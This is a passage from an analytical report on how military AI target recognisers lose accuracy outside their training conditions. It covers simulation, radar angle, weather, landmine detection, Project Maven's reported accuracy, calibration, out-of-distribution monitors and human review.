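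Lockheed Martin makes a stronger claim about an earlier series of tests, in which the X-62A practised evading missiles, saying that more than 100 test points had demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer" (quoted in The Aviationist, 2026). The aircraft was real, but Defense One (2026) reports that the missile warning was simulated. The tests could therefore show that the aircraft manoeuvred as it had in the simulator, but not that the manoeuvre would defeat a real missile.

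Measuring the gap for a policy requires its success rates on the same task in the simulator and in the air. Shield AI comes closest to providing one of these rates. Before live flight, it expected its agent to win more than 90% of matches that the agent started in an attacking position. It gives no matching figure from the real dogfights.

### Rare conditions and unforeseen opponents

Simulation is most valuable for situations that nobody will record in time. Deng gives the example of people standing on their roofs in a flood, which happens too rarely for a rescue system to learn from real footage. A newly fielded enemy tank poses the same problem. Developers can simulate the tank in any weather and from any angle, and label it correctly every time. They can also change one condition, as Camus and colleagues did with the ground, and keep everything else fixed, which would be almost impossible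 in a real field.

Camus and colleagues (2025) suggest that real images of a target are more useful for adjusting the simulation and checking the recogniser than for training it. That seems a sensible use of scarce data. It also means an army with no real images of a new tank can train a recogniser for it within hours but cannot measure how well it works.

The case for simulation is much weaker for systems that score people. A simulated T-72 is correctly labelled by construction, and physics roughly determines its radar echo, but no comparable theory predicts how a militant uses a phone. A developer who invents such records has to decide what militant behaviour looks like, and Deng warns that rules written by people carry those people's biases into the data. Copying the patterns of real records doesn't solve this, because it can reproduce or amplify any bias they contain.

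Simulated opponents may also behave differently from real ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in a simulator. Its practice opponents included other teams' agents, human pilots and DARPA-supplied agents with set behaviours, such as flying like a cruise missile. If a real opponent did something that none of these had done, the 5–0 result would be weak evidence of how the agent would respond.

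Instead of relying only on behaviour written by hand, developers can let simulated opponents learn. Shield AI trains its agents against a league of opponents that also improve, which may produce tactics that no engineer thought of. But the opponents can only use what the simulator contains. If it has no decoys, no agent in the league will learn to use or recognise them, though a real enemy could use them.

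## How much accuracy is lost outside the training conditions

Recognisers nearly always do worse outside their training conditions. In experiments, some models have lost a few percentage points and others most of their accuracy. An army choosing a system would want to know how much accuracy it will lose, which of the available models will lose least, and whether the extra errors will be missed targets or false alarms. The average loss from a known change, such as a steeper radar angle, is fairly regular, but it is much harder to forecast which model will lose the most accuracy.

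### New test sets for old models

Accuracy can fall even on a new test set made to match the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for ImageNet by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that these images were slightly harder, and that the drop did not come from networks adapting to the old test set, which researchers had used for almost a decade. The networks kept nearly the same order on the new images, and each gain on the old test set came with a larger gain on the new one. If the leading networks had merely adapted to the old test set, their gains on the new one would probably have been smaller.

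Most of the accuracy drop on the replicated test set may come from how its images were selected. The selection was meant to match the difficulty of the old and new images, using people's ratings of whether each picture fitted its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that random error in those ratings made the new set harder than intended. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 percentage points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

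Changes that occur in practice cause larger losses. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with such changes, including tumour images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Models trained in the ordinary way scored substantially lower under shift on every dataset, and methods designed to cope with shift did not close the gap. In one dataset, the task is to classify land use in satellite images from later years than the training images. A standard network scored about 53% on average but only about 32% in Africa, the worst region, so the worldwide average would have badly misled someone who planned to use the network there.

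### A change of radar angle

Shaya changed one condition, the depression angle, in measured steps, which none of these comparisons does. The experiment used the 40 civilian vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR. Each network trained on 230 chips per type, taken at one, two or three of the four available angles, and was then tested at every angle missing from its training data. Shaya ran all 14 combinations of training angles with three seeds each. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the networks trained at a single angle. Guessing would score 2.5%.

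| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 82.8 |

The figures on the diagonal come from validation chips at the training angle. A network trained on images taken at 60° scored 82.8% at that angle, so these images are not especially hard. The networks that scored 22 to 42% on them failed because they had not trained at 60°.

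Over all 14 combinations, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya summarizes this as a loss of 15 to 20 points for every 15°, but accuracy drops by about 30 points over the first 15°. Some of that first drop is probably artificial, because the validation chips, unlike the chips from new angles, include near-copies of training chips.

The average does not predict individual cases well. At a gap of 15°, accuracy ranged from 36.7% to 72.5%. Moving from 30° to 45° reduced accuracy much less than moving from 45° to 60°. Direction also mattered, since a network trained at 60° scored 49.8% at 45°, while one trained at 45° scored 41.6% at 60°. A distance measure that is the same in both directions, like the divergence in the bound on field error, cannot explain that difference.

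Shaya suggests that shadows, the strongest echoes and the distortion of tall objects all change fastest at steep angles, but does not test this. It is doubtful for shadows. On flat ground, a vehicle of height $h$ seen at a depression angle $\theta$ casts a shadow of length $h/\tan\theta$. For a truck three metres high, that is 11.2 metres at 15°, 5.2 at 30°, 3.0 at 45° and 1.7 at 60°. Shadow length therefore changes least at steep angles, where the networks did worst.

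Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help on average. At a gap of 15°, networks with one, two and three training angles scored 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy by displacing more useful images. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, but one with half its images from 15° scored 63.9%. Sometimes a distant angle helped, as when replacing half of the images taken at 60° with images taken at 15° raised accuracy at 45° from 49.8% to 56.9%. These results apply to an army dividing a fixed number of images among angles. An army with the budget to collect 230 more images per vehicle at each new angle might do much better, but Shaya did not test this.

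### Gaps in the image library

An army will have images of some vehicles from every angle and of others from only a few. To imitate this, Shaya used training images at two angles for 30 of the 40 vehicle types and at only one angle for the other 10. Shaya then tested at the angle missing from the 10 types' training images. Shaya rotated the types so that each was among the 10 at some point, and always used 230 training images in total for each type.

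Accuracy on the incomplete types, which had no training images at the test angle, was lower when other types had such images than when no type did. For networks trained at 15° and tested at 60°, accuracy on a type was 22.4% when every type lacked images at 60°, but 9.0% when only that type and nine others lacked them. In one group of ten, it was 2.7%, about the same as guessing. The same change lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 28.7% for training at 15° and testing at 45°, but only from 71.0% to 68.6% for training at 30° and testing at 45°.

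This happens because no training image taken at 60° shows any of the 10 incomplete types. The most accurate rule for the training data is therefore never to predict those types at 60°, and the network learned something close to it. It labeled 89.5% of the test images of these types at 60° as one of the other 30 types, compared with 75% for random guessing.

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the problem. The network scored 68.6% on the 30 complete types at 60°, so its overall accuracy would be about 54% if all types were equally common, compared with 22.4% when it is trained without any images from that angle. Adding the missing images for most types thus improves the average but makes the remaining gaps more dangerous. If an army has images of tanks from every angle but of farm lorries from only one, its recogniser might mistake lorries for tanks when the aircraft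 flies higher.

Shaya proposes a check that doesn't require a better network. Because the aircraft always records the radar's angle, software can compare it with the angles in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A similar check would be harder for mud, camouflage or a new kind of terrain.

### Weather seen from a drone

Weather combines several changes at once. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) studied it with MDS-A, a set of aerial images from a simulated city. They trained six copies of a detector to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and buildings, using 1,000 images for each copy. One copy trained on clear weather, and the other five each trained mostly on one effect: snow, dust, falling maple leaves, rain or fog. Three test sets mixed these effects, often with several at high strength.

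The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only if both are.

| Training weather | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
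| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The clear-weather and fog detectors scored almost the same when each was tested in the weather it was trained on. On the first mixed set, however, the fog detector scored 0.55 and the clear-weather detector 0.31. This is probably because the five bad-weather training sets also contained the other effects at low strength, while the clear-weather set contained none. Training on weak rain or dust may have helped the detectors handle heavier rain or dust.

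The fog detector held up much better than the clear-weather one, which a common measure of how different two sets of images look would not have predicted. Ngu and colleagues single out the fog images as particularly far from the test sets on that measure.

They also tried rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps a vehicle. On the second mixed set, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.16 to 0.54, while recall fell from 0.14 to 0.13. Rules like these can remove false alarms, but they can't find objects the detector missed, and it had missed 86% of the objects in that set before the rules were applied.

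The experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar weather from the effect of weather that makes detection harder for any detector, such as fog heavy enough to hide vehicles. A detector trained on the same mixtures would have shown how much of the lost accuracy could be recovered, but Ngu and colleagues did not train one.

### Whether the best model stays the best

The ImageNet re-test suggested that a developer could simply choose the model with the highest test score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in many other datasets in *Accuracy on the Line*. When they plotted accuracy under shift against ordinary accuracy, the models lay close to a straight line, provided that both axes were stretched near 0% and 100%:

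$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P)$$

Here $A_P$ is accuracy on data like the training data, $A_Q$ is accuracy under shift, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the accuracy scale. If $a=-1$ and $b=1$, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy would score 61% under shift, and one with 99% would score 91%. A gain of 9 points on the ordinary test would then correspond to a gain of 30 points under shift.

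Like the bound on field error, the line can't be used to forecast the loss in a new theatre, because estimating $a$ and $b$ requires both labelled field images and several models.

Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations, for example on the tumour images from new hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the models with the best ordinary accuracy can be the worst under shift. They argue that earlier studies compared too narrow a selection of models and so missed such cases. Shortcuts can produce this reversal. For example, classifying tanks and trucks by the ground was more accurate on the ordinary test than classifying them by outline, but less accurate in the new place.

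In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) tested landmine detection, a task closer to military use. They trained 35 detectors on low-altitude photographs from Italy of two types of small landmine, using inert or replica mines on grass and gravel. They then tested each detector on other Italian images and on images from the United States, where the terrain, slope, viewpoint and distance all differed. The detectors are intended for demining, but the same kind of software finds vehicles in drone video.

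The main score, mAP@50, is average precision for the two mine types, where a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough. All 35 detectors scored lower on the American images. The table shows four of them, with the Italian result before the American one.

| Detector | mAP@50 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 → 0.470 | 0.847 → 0.397 | 0.918 → 0.459 |
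| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 → 0.799 | 0.805 → 0.675 | 0.932 → 0.883 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 → 0.746 | 0.785 → 0.575 | 0.901 → 0.859 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 → 0.449 | 0.764 → 0.361 | 0.911 → 0.978 |

Of the 35 detectors, YOLOv12-Small ranked first in Italy but 15th in the United States. RF-DETR-Large rose from 18th to first, and the larger Faster R-CNN from 23rd to second. The correlation between the two scores is only about 0.2 across all the detectors, but about 0.6 among the 24 in the YOLO family of fast detectors. The Italian score was therefore a fair guide for choosing between similar detectors but a poor one for choosing between different designs, which fits the argument that model selection matters.

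The detectors also made different types of errors. In the United States, YOLOv12-Small missed 60% of the mines, and most of its alarms were false. D-FINE-XLarge missed even more, but 98% of its alarms were correct, a higher share than in Italy. Each detector used the confidence threshold that had worked best on Italian validation images. A targeting system with YOLOv12-Small's error pattern would send many false targets to analysts or weapons, while one with D-FINE-XLarge's would send few targets, nearly all of them correct.

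Label shift may inflate precision on the American images, which contain an average of 0.87 mines each, compared with 0.28 in the Italian test images.

Lekhak and colleagues trained each detector only once, so chance may account for small differences in rank, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.799 and 0.470. The benchmark also covers only one move between two countries, and other detectors might do better on a different one.

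Errors in the test labels can look like distribution shift. In the original version of the dataset, the American labels had the names of the two mine types swapped. Five sizes of the YOLOv8 detector, trained on the original labels, averaged 69.4% in Italy and 10.1% in the United States. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the swap and rescored the same outputs, the American average rose to 35.0%. The swap therefore accounted for about 25 of the 59 points that the detectors seemed to lose. After the labels were fully revised and the detectors retrained, they still lost about 45 points.

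### Larger models and broader training

The best argument for broader training comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP and an ordinary network trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on the ImageNet test. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ordinary network scored 32.6%.

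Part of CLIP's robustness may come from training on more kinds of image, so that fewer tests are unfamiliar. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained CLIP models on large web collections from which they had removed either the photographs or the drawings and other renditions. Much of the models' success on a style of image depended on having examples of that style in training. Training on web images is still useful to an army if the web contains images like those from its sensors. The web has many photographs of tanks, but probably far fewer radar images or thermal views from drones.

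The most robust landmine detector, RF-DETR-Large, uses a large version of DINOv2, which was trained on a broad collection of unlabeled images. It scored 0.799 on the American images, while the version with a smaller DINOv2 scored 0.600. In each of the five detector families with sizes from "Nano" to "XLarge", the largest detector also beat the smallest on these images.

But the largest detector scored highest in only four of the nine families. In the D-FINE family, for example, the second largest scored 0.569 and the largest 0.449. The two Faster R-CNN detectors use a much older design and had no DINOv2 pretraining, yet they scored 0.723 and 0.746, well above the smaller RF-DETR. Lekhak and colleagues conclude that design and learned features seem to matter more than size. But they did not vary design, features and size one at a time, and the detectors received images at different resolutions,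 which could matter for objects as small as landmines.

Pretraining on data from the right sensor does not guarantee robustness either, as SARATR-X's poor results on new radar scenes show. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) also warns that large pretrained vision models can remain vulnerable to distribution shift.

Varied training data usually seems to help, especially when it includes something like the new conditions, while size alone seems unreliable. Speed is also a constraint. On the same powerful graphics card, RF-DETR-Large processed 22 images a second and YOLOv12-Small processed 401. A small drone's onboard computer is much weaker, so the detector that loses the least accuracy in a new country may be too slow to steer by.

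### What is known about Maven's accuracy

In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known accuracy figures for a military system in use, which put Maven's accuracy at about 60% for tanks and 30% in snow. York adds that soldiers identified tanks 84% of the time. These figures are more than two years old and came without a published test design, so it is unclear how many images the test used, whether the soldiers saw the same ones, and whether "60% of the time" is recall or some other measure. If it is recall, it does not measure false alarms.

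Later accounts have reported the figures even less precisely. In March 2026, Military Times still quoted them, but for objects in general rather than tanks, and with accuracy below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility rather than in snow.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, gave newer figures in an interview with The Wire China. She said that recognisers that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, puts accuracy before the drop at 70%, in Afghanistan. Manson also said in the interview that accuracy fell to between 10 and 30% in Ukraine. The recognisers failed in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off.

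A drop from 70% to 30% is consistent with the controlled experiments, where changes of angle, weather and country often lowered accuracy by 30 points or more. This makes the Maven figures believable, but they all come from Bloomberg or one of its reporters, so the newer figures don't independently confirm the older ones. Manson also said that the team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline. The 84% figure for soldiers may come from a later comparison.

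Poor labels make the figures even harder to interpret. According to Manson, the first labellers were military volunteers who labelled inconsistently, and problems persist even though the agency that oversees part of the project has a $700 million labelling contract. If the test images had similar faults, some of the recognisers' apparent errors may have been labelling errors.

Maven had problems besides distribution shift. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the same book, says that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Yet Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that the models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. A recogniser can be inaccurate even in the conditions it was trained on, in which case only part of its low accuracy elsewhere is due to the change in conditions.

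Retraining recovered some of the accuracy in Ukraine. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says the Americans gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the recognisers overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. She told The Wire China that the scores began to rise again but that this took time, and she gave no figure for how far they rose. Tanks queuing on a road are easier to find than tanks hidden in a wood, so a good score on the column would not have shown that the recogniser was ready for the rest of the war.

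Gathering data in advance has not fully solved the problem. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships before any conflict. The resulting software recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson reports that it is still far less accurate than anyone would want. On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can disrupt tracking. Outsiders have little chance of checking any of this because, according to Kraus, Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

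## Confidence and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US Air Force target recogniser that did well under ideal conditions, when its sensor viewed the ground at an angle and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that when the program received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90% confidence.

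The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy. A drop this large is plausible, since Shaya's radar networks scored 22.4% when trained at 15° and tested at 60°. Defense One does not give the number of images or explain how the 90% was calculated. It describes only an experiment, but some later accounts make the test sound closer to combat. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions".

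The system's confidence worried Simpson more than its errors did. If its confidence had fallen along with its accuracy, an operator could have set aside the low-confidence answers.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If $c(x)$ is the model's confidence in its answer $f(x)$, calibration means that for every value $c$,

$$\Pr[f(x)=y \mid c(x)=c] = c$$

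To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its test answers into buckets by confidence. In each bucket they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_s$ in each bucket:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_s - \text{confidence}_s\right|$$

Suppose a recogniser gives 800 answers with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 200 with 60% confidence, of which 50% are right. Its calibration error is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ percentage points. If the 90% confidence in the Air Force test was an average, the calibration error there was at least 65 points, because the weighted sum of the gaps can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

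Good calibration alone does not make confidence scores useful. A recogniser that reported 25% confidence for every overhead image would have been perfectly calibrated in that test, but its scores would not have helped anyone tell which quarter of its answers were right.

### Why a model can be certain about an unseen object

The formula that turns raw scores into confidence uses only the differences between the scores. With two classes it becomes

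$$p_{\text{tank}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{tank}}-z_{\text{truck}})}}$$

Scores of 12 for "tank" and 6 for "truck" give a confidence of 99.75% in "tank". Scores of −4 and −10 give the same confidence, even though scores that low might indicate that the object is neither. Suppose the recogniser tells tanks from trucks mainly by the long barrel, and it receives an image of a mobile crane with its boom lowered. The boom could produce a large difference between the scores, and the recogniser would then label the crane a tank with confidence near 100%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model trained on cars and trucks confidently labels a dog as a truck.

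Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant $T$ chosen on held-out familiar data. If the recogniser is right 95% of the time when its scores differ by 6, a $T$ of 2 halves the difference and lowers the confidence from 99.75% to 95.3%. The predicted labels stay the same. But the familiar data contain no information about how often answers with a difference of 6 are right from a new angle. If such answers are right only 25% of the time from overhead, the corrected recogniser will still report 95% confidence.

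In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image networks on 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions, but the calibration error grew considerably as the distortions became stronger. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained networks, performed best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

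Some newer networks are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that ConvNeXt, the network family Shaya used for radar, was less confident than its accuracy justified on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It was right 86.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 9.4 points. Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly offset this underconfidence and left some newer networks better calibrated than they were on the ordinary photographs.

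Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs to 1.6 points. For EVA, another recent network, it increased the error at the two strongest levels of distortion, by 1.8 and 3.4 points. Hekler and colleagues also found that results from ImageNet transferred poorly to four medical datasets, so an army can't assume that a ConvNeXt radar recogniser would also be cautious.

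In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new places. Networks first trained on large, broad image collections were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further.

For single networks, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the data used for the correction, about one for every ten familiar images, also improved calibration under shift. This probably works by lowering confidence in general, which would explain why it often worsened calibration on familiar data. With ensembles, the textures often worsened calibration under shift as well. An army that corrects its recogniser's confidence therefore has to choose a method suited to either familiar or unfamiliar conditions,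 usually without knowing which it will face.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

In a new theatre, an army has plenty of images but few labels, so it might estimate the recogniser's accuracy from its average confidence. In the Air Force test, this would have given an estimate of 90%, when the actual accuracy was 25%.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested this method on a sea radar in Yantai, China. Their detectors had to distinguish the echoes of targets, such as buoys and cargo ships, from those of the sea. They trained eight detectors, each on a single 65-second recording, and tested each on 70 other recordings from different hours and sea states.

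Error rates estimated from average confidence were off by an average of 32 percentage points when the detectors had two classes and 38 points when they had five. In many recordings the estimates were much too low, especially when the detectors performed badly. Estimates from four other methods, some tuned on familiar data, were off by 27 to 36 points. These averages give recordings with high error rates as much weight as those with low ones, so the estimates for a typical recording may have been closer.

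Zang and colleagues propose estimating the error rate by comparing the detector's outputs with the class proportions in the training data. Suppose that half the training echoes came from targets, and that in a rougher sea the detector labels every echo "sea" with 99% confidence. Average confidence implies an error rate of 1%. The new method gives 50%, because half the echoes should have been labeled as targets. In the tests, a refined version's estimates were off by 2 to 6 percentage points.

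The method assumes that the class proportions have not changed. If the ships in this example had left, the detector would be right to label every echo "sea", but the method's estimate of the error rate would still be 50%. The method is suited to a change in the waves, but under label shift its estimate can be as wrong as one based on average confidence. The detector's outputs are the same in both cases, so they can't show which change has occurred.

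### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also try to flag individual inputs that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. This is out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it seems, and software flags the inputs that score above a threshold. The main methods use different signals:

- **Confidence.** The detector flags inputs for which the recogniser's highest class confidence is low. This costs almost nothing, because the recogniser calculates its confidence anyway.
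- **Distance in feature space.** Just before its final step, a network has turned the image into a list of numbers, its features. The detector measures how far these lie from the features of training images, for example from the average of the nearest class.
- **Disagreement between models.** Several separately trained copies label the same image, and the detector flags it if their answers differ. A cheaper version, called dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

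The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%. Other tests set the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly, then report its error rate on the other group.

How well a system detects unfamiliar inputs in a test depends heavily on which inputs the test uses. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes "near" inputs, which belong to new but similar classes, from "far" inputs, which have very different content. For a recogniser of military vehicles, a new model of tank is near, while a page of handwriting is far. A recogniser that flags the handwriting as unfamiliar may still fail to flag the tank.

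Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested radar images of unfamiliar ships that resembled the training data. They removed one of three ship types from the training data and measured how well each signal detected that type later. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for the best of six pretrained networks, so it overstates how well every method performs.

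| Dataset and unseen ship | Confidence | Dropout | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9 | 51.7 | 59.6 |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1 | 49.0 | 66.3 |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5 | 50.2 | 87.9 |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0 | 52.0 | 82.9 |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4 | 51.5 | 48.0 |

In three of the six cases, even the best confidence score was below 50%, so the networks tended to be more confident about the unseen type than about the types they knew. Dropout was no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence against disagreement in general, because Awais and colleagues applied dropout only to a small final part of each network and did not compare separately trained copies.

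Feature distance did best overall. It detected unseen tankers well in FUSARShip, where the radar resolution is about 1.5 metres, but not at all in OpenSARShip, where it is about 20 metres. Tankers and cargo ships may look too similar in the coarser images.

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are built into the methods. Confidence measures how strongly the model favours one known label over the others, so it can also be low for a familiar but ambiguous image. Distance fails when the training task did not require the network to learn the relevant features. In one demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. Telling those three classes apart does not require the features that separate cats from dogs, and the distance method's AUROC was only 53.7%. The most useful features also differed between sets of unfamiliar images, so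 engineers can't choose them without knowing what the system will encounter.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, though they add that the conditions for these proofs may not hold in practice. One obstacle is that a new vehicle may produce the same radar image as a familiar one, in which case no detector that uses only the image can tell them apart.

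Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful results by relaxing the definition of learning. The stricter definition requires a fixed amount of data to be enough in every case the theory covers, while the looser one lets the amount depend on the case. Several problems that are impossible under the stricter definition then become solvable. This is of limited help to an army, because it may not know which case it faces and so can't tell when it has collected enough data.

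### Unfamiliar does not always mean wrong

A detector can also flag inputs that the recogniser handles well. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and other US Navy and Air Force researchers (2025) trained recognisers on simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They set a detector based on feature distance to flag about 1% of images like those in training. For four recognisers they examined closely, the detector flagged 48 to 92% of the same kind of simulated images without the added noise, yet the recognisers labelled 91 to 99% of these images correctly.

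On real MSTAR images, the flags were more informative. All four recognisers were 10 to 24 points more accurate on unflagged images than on flagged ones, but the flags caught only about a quarter of one recogniser's errors and about half of the errors made by the other three. Rainey and colleagues conclude that flags cannot replace measuring accuracy. That is fair, though on the real images the flags would still have helped an analyst decide what to check first.

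A system that searches a whole scene must first pick out objects, and *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the system may overlook an unknown object. A monitor that examines only the objects found can't flag the ones the system missed.

Simpler checks can help where the relevant condition is known. Hodge and colleagues describe the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers have designed a system and argued that it is safe. The Air Force's recogniser received data from a different sensor at a different angle, and software could have checked the sensor and angle against a list of approved conditions without analysing the image. Hodge and colleagues add that the training data may poorly cover some inputs within the approved domain, so such a list can't replace the other detectors.

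### What a monitor lets through

A monitor that catches most unfamiliar inputs can still leave many errors behind. Suppose a recogniser is right on 90% of familiar inputs and 25% of unfamiliar ones. A monitor flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and sends them to an analyst. Suppose also that, within each group, the monitor is equally likely to flag right and wrong answers. For 10,000 inputs, the results are:

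| Unfamiliar inputs | Flagged | Unflagged | Errors among unflagged | Error rate, unflagged | Error rate with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 1,250 | 8,750 | 1,005 | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Nine in ten | 7,250 | 2,750 | 1,445 | 52.5% | 68.5% |

The monitor is equally good in both rows, missing a fifth of the unfamiliar inputs. When nine tenths of the inputs are unfamiliar, the ones it misses outnumber the familiar inputs by almost two to one, and more than half of the answers that pass are wrong. A developer who tested the system with one unfamiliar input in ten would have measured an error rate of 11.5%.

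The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses. The error rate in the second row would be 3.5% if the recogniser labelled all the missed inputs correctly, and 69% if it labelled them all incorrectly. Monitors based on confidence are particularly at risk of the higher rate, because they miss the errors that the recogniser makes with high confidence.

The share of inputs flagged rises from 12.5% in the first row to 72.5% in the second, and a commander could stop using the system on that evidence alone. Tests on whole batches of data work similarly. Steier and colleagues recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a quantity in two samples. Their work concerned network security, but an army could apply the test to image brightness or to the recogniser's confidence. A batch test can detect a gradual change even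 if no single image looks strange.

A low number of flags is weaker evidence that the inputs are familiar. For the tankers in OpenSARShip, feature distance was no better than guessing. Such a monitor might flag 5% of familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so the share flagged would stay at 5% however many unfamiliar inputs arrived. If nine tenths of the inputs were unfamiliar, 68.5% of the unflagged answers would be wrong, the same as with no monitor.

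### What a human reviewer can add

Armies also rely on people to catch errors that software misses. The main concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. During the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that their system had misidentified as a missile, killing both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that a British inquiry found several causes, including how the Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing, so the crew's trust in the label can't be the whole explanation.

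A confident wrong label can mislead even a careful reviewer. Suppose a recogniser reports a missile with 90% confidence, but the reviewer, who judges such images correctly 80% of the time, thinks the object is something else. Taken at face value, the recogniser's confidence gives odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a missile, and the reviewer's judgement counts 4 to 1 against. The combined odds are 9 to 4, or a 69% probability of a missile, so the reviewer could reasonably accept the label.

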